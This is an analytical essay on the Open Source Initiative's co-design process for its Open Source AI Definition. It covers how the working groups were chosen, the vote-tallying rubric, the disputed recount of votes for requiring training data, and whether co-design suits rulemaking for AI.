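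The most serious complaint was about how Joyce chose the working groups. Critics on the forum asked who had selected the experts and by what criteria, and Johnston alleged a strong selection bias. He objected that large AI companies got a vote while he and his open source AI project did not. Joyce had partly answered these questions months earlier in *Report on working group recommendations*. She wrote that the outreach aimed to include more people of color, "particularly women and individuals from the Global South", and that each group also had one or two creators of the system or advisers on it. OSI later replied that co-design was meant to be inclusive and representative of many interests, not democratic.

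That reply justifies seeking out people whom an open call would miss, but it is a weaker justification for seeking out the companies, which needed little help to be heard. Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 group worked for Meta, and three of the six in the Pythia group worked for EleutherAI, which made Pythia. Their technical knowledge was useful, but in groups this small, a few insiders could have influenced the outcome.

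Some companies made the opposite complaint, telling OSI that they never had time to form an official position because the process moved quickly and took comments only in public. An employee could volunteer, but getting a statement approved by senior management took longer. OSI accepted in its final report that relying on public feedback had "discriminated against some stakeholders".

After the release, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asked for anonymous comments in *Seeking Your Feedback on the Co-Design Process* (2024) but got only nine responses. According to OSI's *Feedback Report*, the respondents' most common activity was commenting on the forum. The survey asked for no demographic information, so it can't show whether the people Joyce had sought out felt included. One respondent wished that more working group members had shared their views on the forum, where most of the criticism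 appeared. Another wanted technical terms to be taught first, so that everyone started the discussion with the same background.

OSI drew a similar lesson. Although it called its efforts to include the Global South and underrepresented communities "a notable success", it recommended that future processes combine online and in-person meetings from the start and give participants learning materials beforehand. It may soon have a chance to try this, since the activities planned in its *Open Source AI Fellowship* include workshops with a range of stakeholders on the definition's impact and possible revisions.

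## Co-design as a way to make rules for AI

According to the TFiR summary, Joyce described co-design as people affected by a problem working together on a solution, all sharing knowledge and decision-making power. The Open Source Initiative's profile of her defines it similarly and adds that the method can combine diverging views into one "just, cohesive and feasible standard".

She made the case again in September 2024 at Nerdearla in Buenos Aires. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, she stressed that stakeholders across industries and continents should shape the definition, and described activities on five continents with participants from more than 35 countries. All of these sources concern that one definition, and none shows her proposing co-design as a general way to govern AI.

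### Where the method comes from

Co-design grew out of participatory design, which began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted workers to have a say in the computer systems their employers were introducing. The first work that OSI's profile cites for the method is *Design Justice* (2020) by the design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock. The book argues that design tends to reproduce existing inequalities, and that the communities who live with the results should lead the work, with professional designers as facilitators. Joyce's firm describes its own role in a similar way.

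The profile uses the term "co-design" more loosely than the book, treating it as the same thing as participatory design and human-centered design. But a company can practice human-centered design by interviewing its users and then making every decision itself, which is only consultation. Co-design is supposed to give participants part of the decision.

Co-design also differs from a majority vote, which needs a defined electorate whose members count equally. A co-design facilitator chooses participants to cover a range of interests, so the number of people on each side doesn't mean much. The accounts of Joyce's talk and interview give no rule for settling disagreements among participants, though she used a vote in early 2024.

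### How Joyce turned votes into a recommendation

Each of the four working groups went through the components of one system (Llama 2, Pythia, BLOOM or OpenCV). *Report from Pythia working group* lists the questions members answered. To decide what people need to *use* the system, they asked what it takes to give it an input and get an output. For *modify*, they asked what it takes to get a different output. For *study*, they asked what someone needs in order to understand how the developers built the system and what biases it has. For *share*, they asked what others need to run it.

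A member could mark a component as required for any of the four freedoms, and so could give it up to four votes. Joyce added up the votes from all four groups and calculated μ, the mean number of votes per component. She then sorted the components by comparing their totals with μ:

| Total votes | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 2μ or more | Required |
| 1.5μ to 2μ | Likely required |
| μ to 1.5μ | Maybe required |
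| 0.5μ to μ | Likely not required |
| Below 0.5μ | Not required |

The votes placed training datasets in the "maybe required" category. When a member of the Llama 2 group asked where the cut-off would fall, Joyce replied in *Report on working group recommendations* that draft 0.0.6 set it after "likely required", which excluded training datasets from the requirements. She pointed to "a pretty big drop-off" in votes between the data-preparation code and the datasets, and said "this felt like a reasonable place to draw the line".

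This way of counting has a flaw unrelated to the later dispute, which is that it favors components people need for several freedoms over those they need for only one. Someone can run a model without its training data, so the data was unlikely to get many votes under "use". But the vote tables in the Pythia report and in *Report from BLOOM working group* show that no component got more votes than training data under "study". The definition promises all four freedoms, so it should require any component that is essential to one of them, even one that matters little to the others.

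A tally couldn't reflect some of the groups' comments. The BLOOM group had described "other libraries or code artifacts", the category with the highest total, as a catch-all and suggested splitting it up. The Pythia group noted that checking compliance with privacy laws might require access to training data or thorough documentation of it.

The sample was also smaller than OSI had planned. In its slides for FOSDEM 2024, an open source conference in Brussels, OSI listed Mistral, Phi-2 and OLMo as well, and said it would generalize after repeating the exercise "enough times". When forum members asked for a Mistral group, OSI replied that the four sets of votes were very similar and that it was following "a time-based release schedule".

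### The disputed count

In September 2024, in the week of Joyce's Nerdearla talk, Sam Johnston challenged the result on OSI's forum. OSI had counted 20 votes for requiring training data. Johnston went back to the groups' reports and, in *We heard you*, counted 28:

| Required to | BLOOM | OpenCV | Pythia | Llama 2 | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Study | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
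| Modify | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Share | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **All four freedoms** | **11** | **10** | **4** | **3** | **28** |

The difference came from the Llama 2 group, whose members could vote −1 to say that a component was not necessary. OSI had subtracted those votes from the combined totals. Members of the other three groups could not vote −1, so in effect people in the Llama 2 group had canceled votes cast in the others. Comparing OSI's breakdown with Johnston's shows that five of the eight missing votes were under "use", two under "study" and one under "share".

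Nick Vidal of OSI replied after talking to Joyce and Maffulli. In *We heard you* he passed on Joyce's explanation that the organizers had removed the negative option for the later groups to keep the voting simple. "It's really no more than that," she added. Vidal wrote that OSI should have counted every −1 as 0, said Johnston's analysis was correct, and apologized. Johnston thanked him, apologized for having pushed so hard, and said the error made more sense with this context. He still wanted the definition to require datasets.

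According to its final report, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) removed the −1 votes, tabulated the data again and ended up "with the same results". Johnston had already drawn the opposite conclusion from his own count. A comment written on OSI's forum soon after the apology, apparently also by him, says the vote "was misinterpreted and demands the data".

Readers can check this because Johnston posted corrected totals for all 27 components in his tally. They add up to 529 votes, so the mean, μ, is about 19.6. A component needs at least 1.5μ, or 29.4 votes, to be "likely required". Training data has 28, so it remains a "maybe", as OSI said. Correcting the error adds votes for training data but also for other components, which raises the mean.

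Johnston's argument works only if the mean doesn't change. He counted 92 negative votes in the Llama 2 group. Subtracting them gives 437 votes and an old mean of about 16.2.

| Votes for training data | Mean used | Votes divided by mean | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, as OSI first counted | 16.2 (old) | 1.2 | Maybe required |
| 28, corrected | 19.6 (corrected) | 1.4 | Maybe required |
| 28, corrected | 16.2 (old) | 1.7 | Likely required |

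The last row would have put training data above the line, but the comparison isn't fair because it restores canceled votes only for training data.

One of Johnston's two other arguments was that "training, validation and testing code" was required despite getting only 25 votes. But the groups had used slightly different lists of components, and the 25 votes leave out groups that voted on training code separately. Adding their 13 votes for training code gives 38, well ahead of training data.

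He also suggested combining training and testing data, which would bring the total to 32 votes, and said this would make the data "required". With his corrected totals, the combined data would only be "likely required", which is still above the line. But if the overlapping rows for code are also combined, the mean rises to about 22 and the data drops back to "maybe".

OSI was right that the corrected count, under Joyce's rubric, leaves training data where it was. But two more votes would have moved it above the line, and combining different rows can change the result. The drop-off Joyce mentioned is also not very striking in the corrected totals, which are 35 votes for data preprocessing code, 30 for supporting tools and 28 for training data.

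Johnston tried k-means clustering, a statistical method, to sort components into groups with similar vote totals. With two groups, training data falls in the upper one, but so do research papers and benchmarking datasets. With three groups, training data falls in the middle one. Johnston had to choose the number of groups, much as Joyce had to choose where to set the cutoff, so the votes can't settle whether an open source AI system must include its training data.

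Johnston also suspected corporate influence. He reported that a Meta lawyer in the Llama 2 group had always voted against requiring data. But 49 of the group's 92 negative votes came from the member who posts as "zack", evidently the computer scientist Stefano Zacchiroli. Zacchiroli said he had consistently voted that people need training data to study and modify a system. If his votes had counted against that, he wrote, the voting system "was nonsense". The negative votes seem much more likely to have come from a confusing ballot than from a plan by Meta, and setting them all to zero doesn't change the category.

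### A signal or an election

The broader defense from the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was that the vote had never been an election. In *We heard you*, it wrote that the split over training data had given it only "a working hypothesis". OSI would require details about the data and the code for processing it and for training, then see whether any clearly unsuitable systems passed. Its final report calls the votes a "stakeholder-based signal" for people to criticize on the forum, and says the cutoff below "likely required" was arbitrary.

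Some evidence from before the dispute supports this. In March 2024, Joyce posted the results for public comment, and an OSI reply in the same thread called the work "exploratory research". Exploratory research was also a sensible use of four small groups, which could show what practitioners thought they needed without representing everyone.

Participants could reasonably have expected their votes to count for more than OSI later said they did. Joyce's post said the groups had met "to vote on which components should be required" and that the organizers had tried to make the groups as representative as possible. OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* update of March 4 called the compiled votes "a major milestone of the co-design process". OSI put the recommendations into draft 0.0.6 on March 10, nine days after publishing them. But in September, OSI said at a public meeting that the results were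 never meant to be scientific, representative or democratic, according to Johnston's transcript in *The Missing Third Leg*.

Johnston went further and argued that OSI had decided the matter in advance. His best evidence is from the first town hall, in January 2024, where someone asked whether full access to the training data was necessary or a detailed description would be enough. Version 1.0 requires a detailed description. The question shows that the idea was there from the beginning, but not that OSI had already chosen it.

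Zacchiroli's objection is harder to dismiss, because he had taken part in the process and did not dispute OSI's right to decide. In *We heard you*, he asked OSI not to claim that its decision rested on a consensus of the working groups, "because I don't think there ever was one". He thought the groups had split about evenly on data. This fits Johnston's finding that 16 people had voted to require training data, as the groups had 32 members. OSI agreed that the results were not a consensus.

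Zacchiroli saw leaving out the data as a political decision that OSI was entitled to make. He thought the draft could do some good and later endorsed version 1.0, though he would have reserved the name "open source AI" for systems that include their data. His description seems right, since the working groups gave advice, Joyce turned it into a recommendation, and OSI decided. The process was closer to careful consultation than to shared decision-making, at least on the question participants cared about most.

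Johnston preferred the "rough consensus" of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Under that rule, a majority can't override an objection until the group has properly considered it and explained why other issues outweigh it. This would have suited Joyce's process better than a vote, because it doesn't depend on who is in the group. But it might not have produced agreement by October, since OSI's critics didn't accept its reason for leaving out the data.

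### What OSI said it would do differently

The Open Source Initiative's final report includes a list of lessons, though it is unclear which of them are Joyce's. OSI found that some companies had lost interest because the process was too open-ended, while other participants thought its parts didn't fit together. It recommended a clear plan from the beginning and more coordination between working groups. Better coordination might have prevented the counting error, which happened because the groups had different ballots and nobody noticed the difference when adding up the results.

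OSI also admitted that the fast pace had sometimes hindered consensus. It recommended a longer timetable with breaks for reflection, which is close to the slower process it had first proposed and its partners had rejected. OSI wrote in the report that a "few" people misunderstood the vote as a form of democratic representation. This blames participants too much, given how OSI had described the vote. Its recommendation that future processes use different ways of building consensus for different stakeholders is better.

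The report's last lesson is that upkeep requires defined roles, regular reviews and a way to deal with people who still disagree. These would also have helped in 2024, when critics had no formal way to appeal and argued their case on the forum.

### Whether co-design suits AI

The episode offers some support for the method. OSI put the votes in a public spreadsheet under members' initials, and an outsider found a mistake that the organizers had missed for six months. A private committee could have made the same mistake without anyone knowing. But the openness also let Johnston work out how individual members had voted, and another forum member thought OSI should have protected their privacy.

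The Software Freedom Conservancy (2024), a nonprofit that supports free software projects, argued that OSI had only a tiny sample of generative AI systems to examine in 2024, and that deciding so early created a bias toward accepting what the first companies had done. For example, the working groups considered what people need in order to study or modify four existing systems, so their answers depended on how developers already worked. Better voting or more participants would not have removed that bias. This problem is particularly difficult for rules about AI because practices can change within months of a decision.

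The Conservancy also said OSI had "disenfranchised the users and content creators" whose interests were at stake. OSI had invited such people in principle. They could vote on which components a developer should publish, but the working groups had no way to take up a content creator's objection to companies training on her work.

Joyce's process produced a voluntary standard, which is an easier case than law because companies can ignore a definition they dislike and critics can publish a rival one. People can't opt out of a law, so a government that used co-design would still need an accountable body to make the final decision and a way for people to challenge it. OSI's experience suggests that co-design is useful for finding out what different groups need, but much less useful for choosing between them when they disagree.

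OSI seemed to accept that the choice was not final. In slides for the OSPO Alliance in January 2025, it called version 1.0 "a conversation starter" and proposed a working group that year to address the major issues, followed by a further process in 2026.
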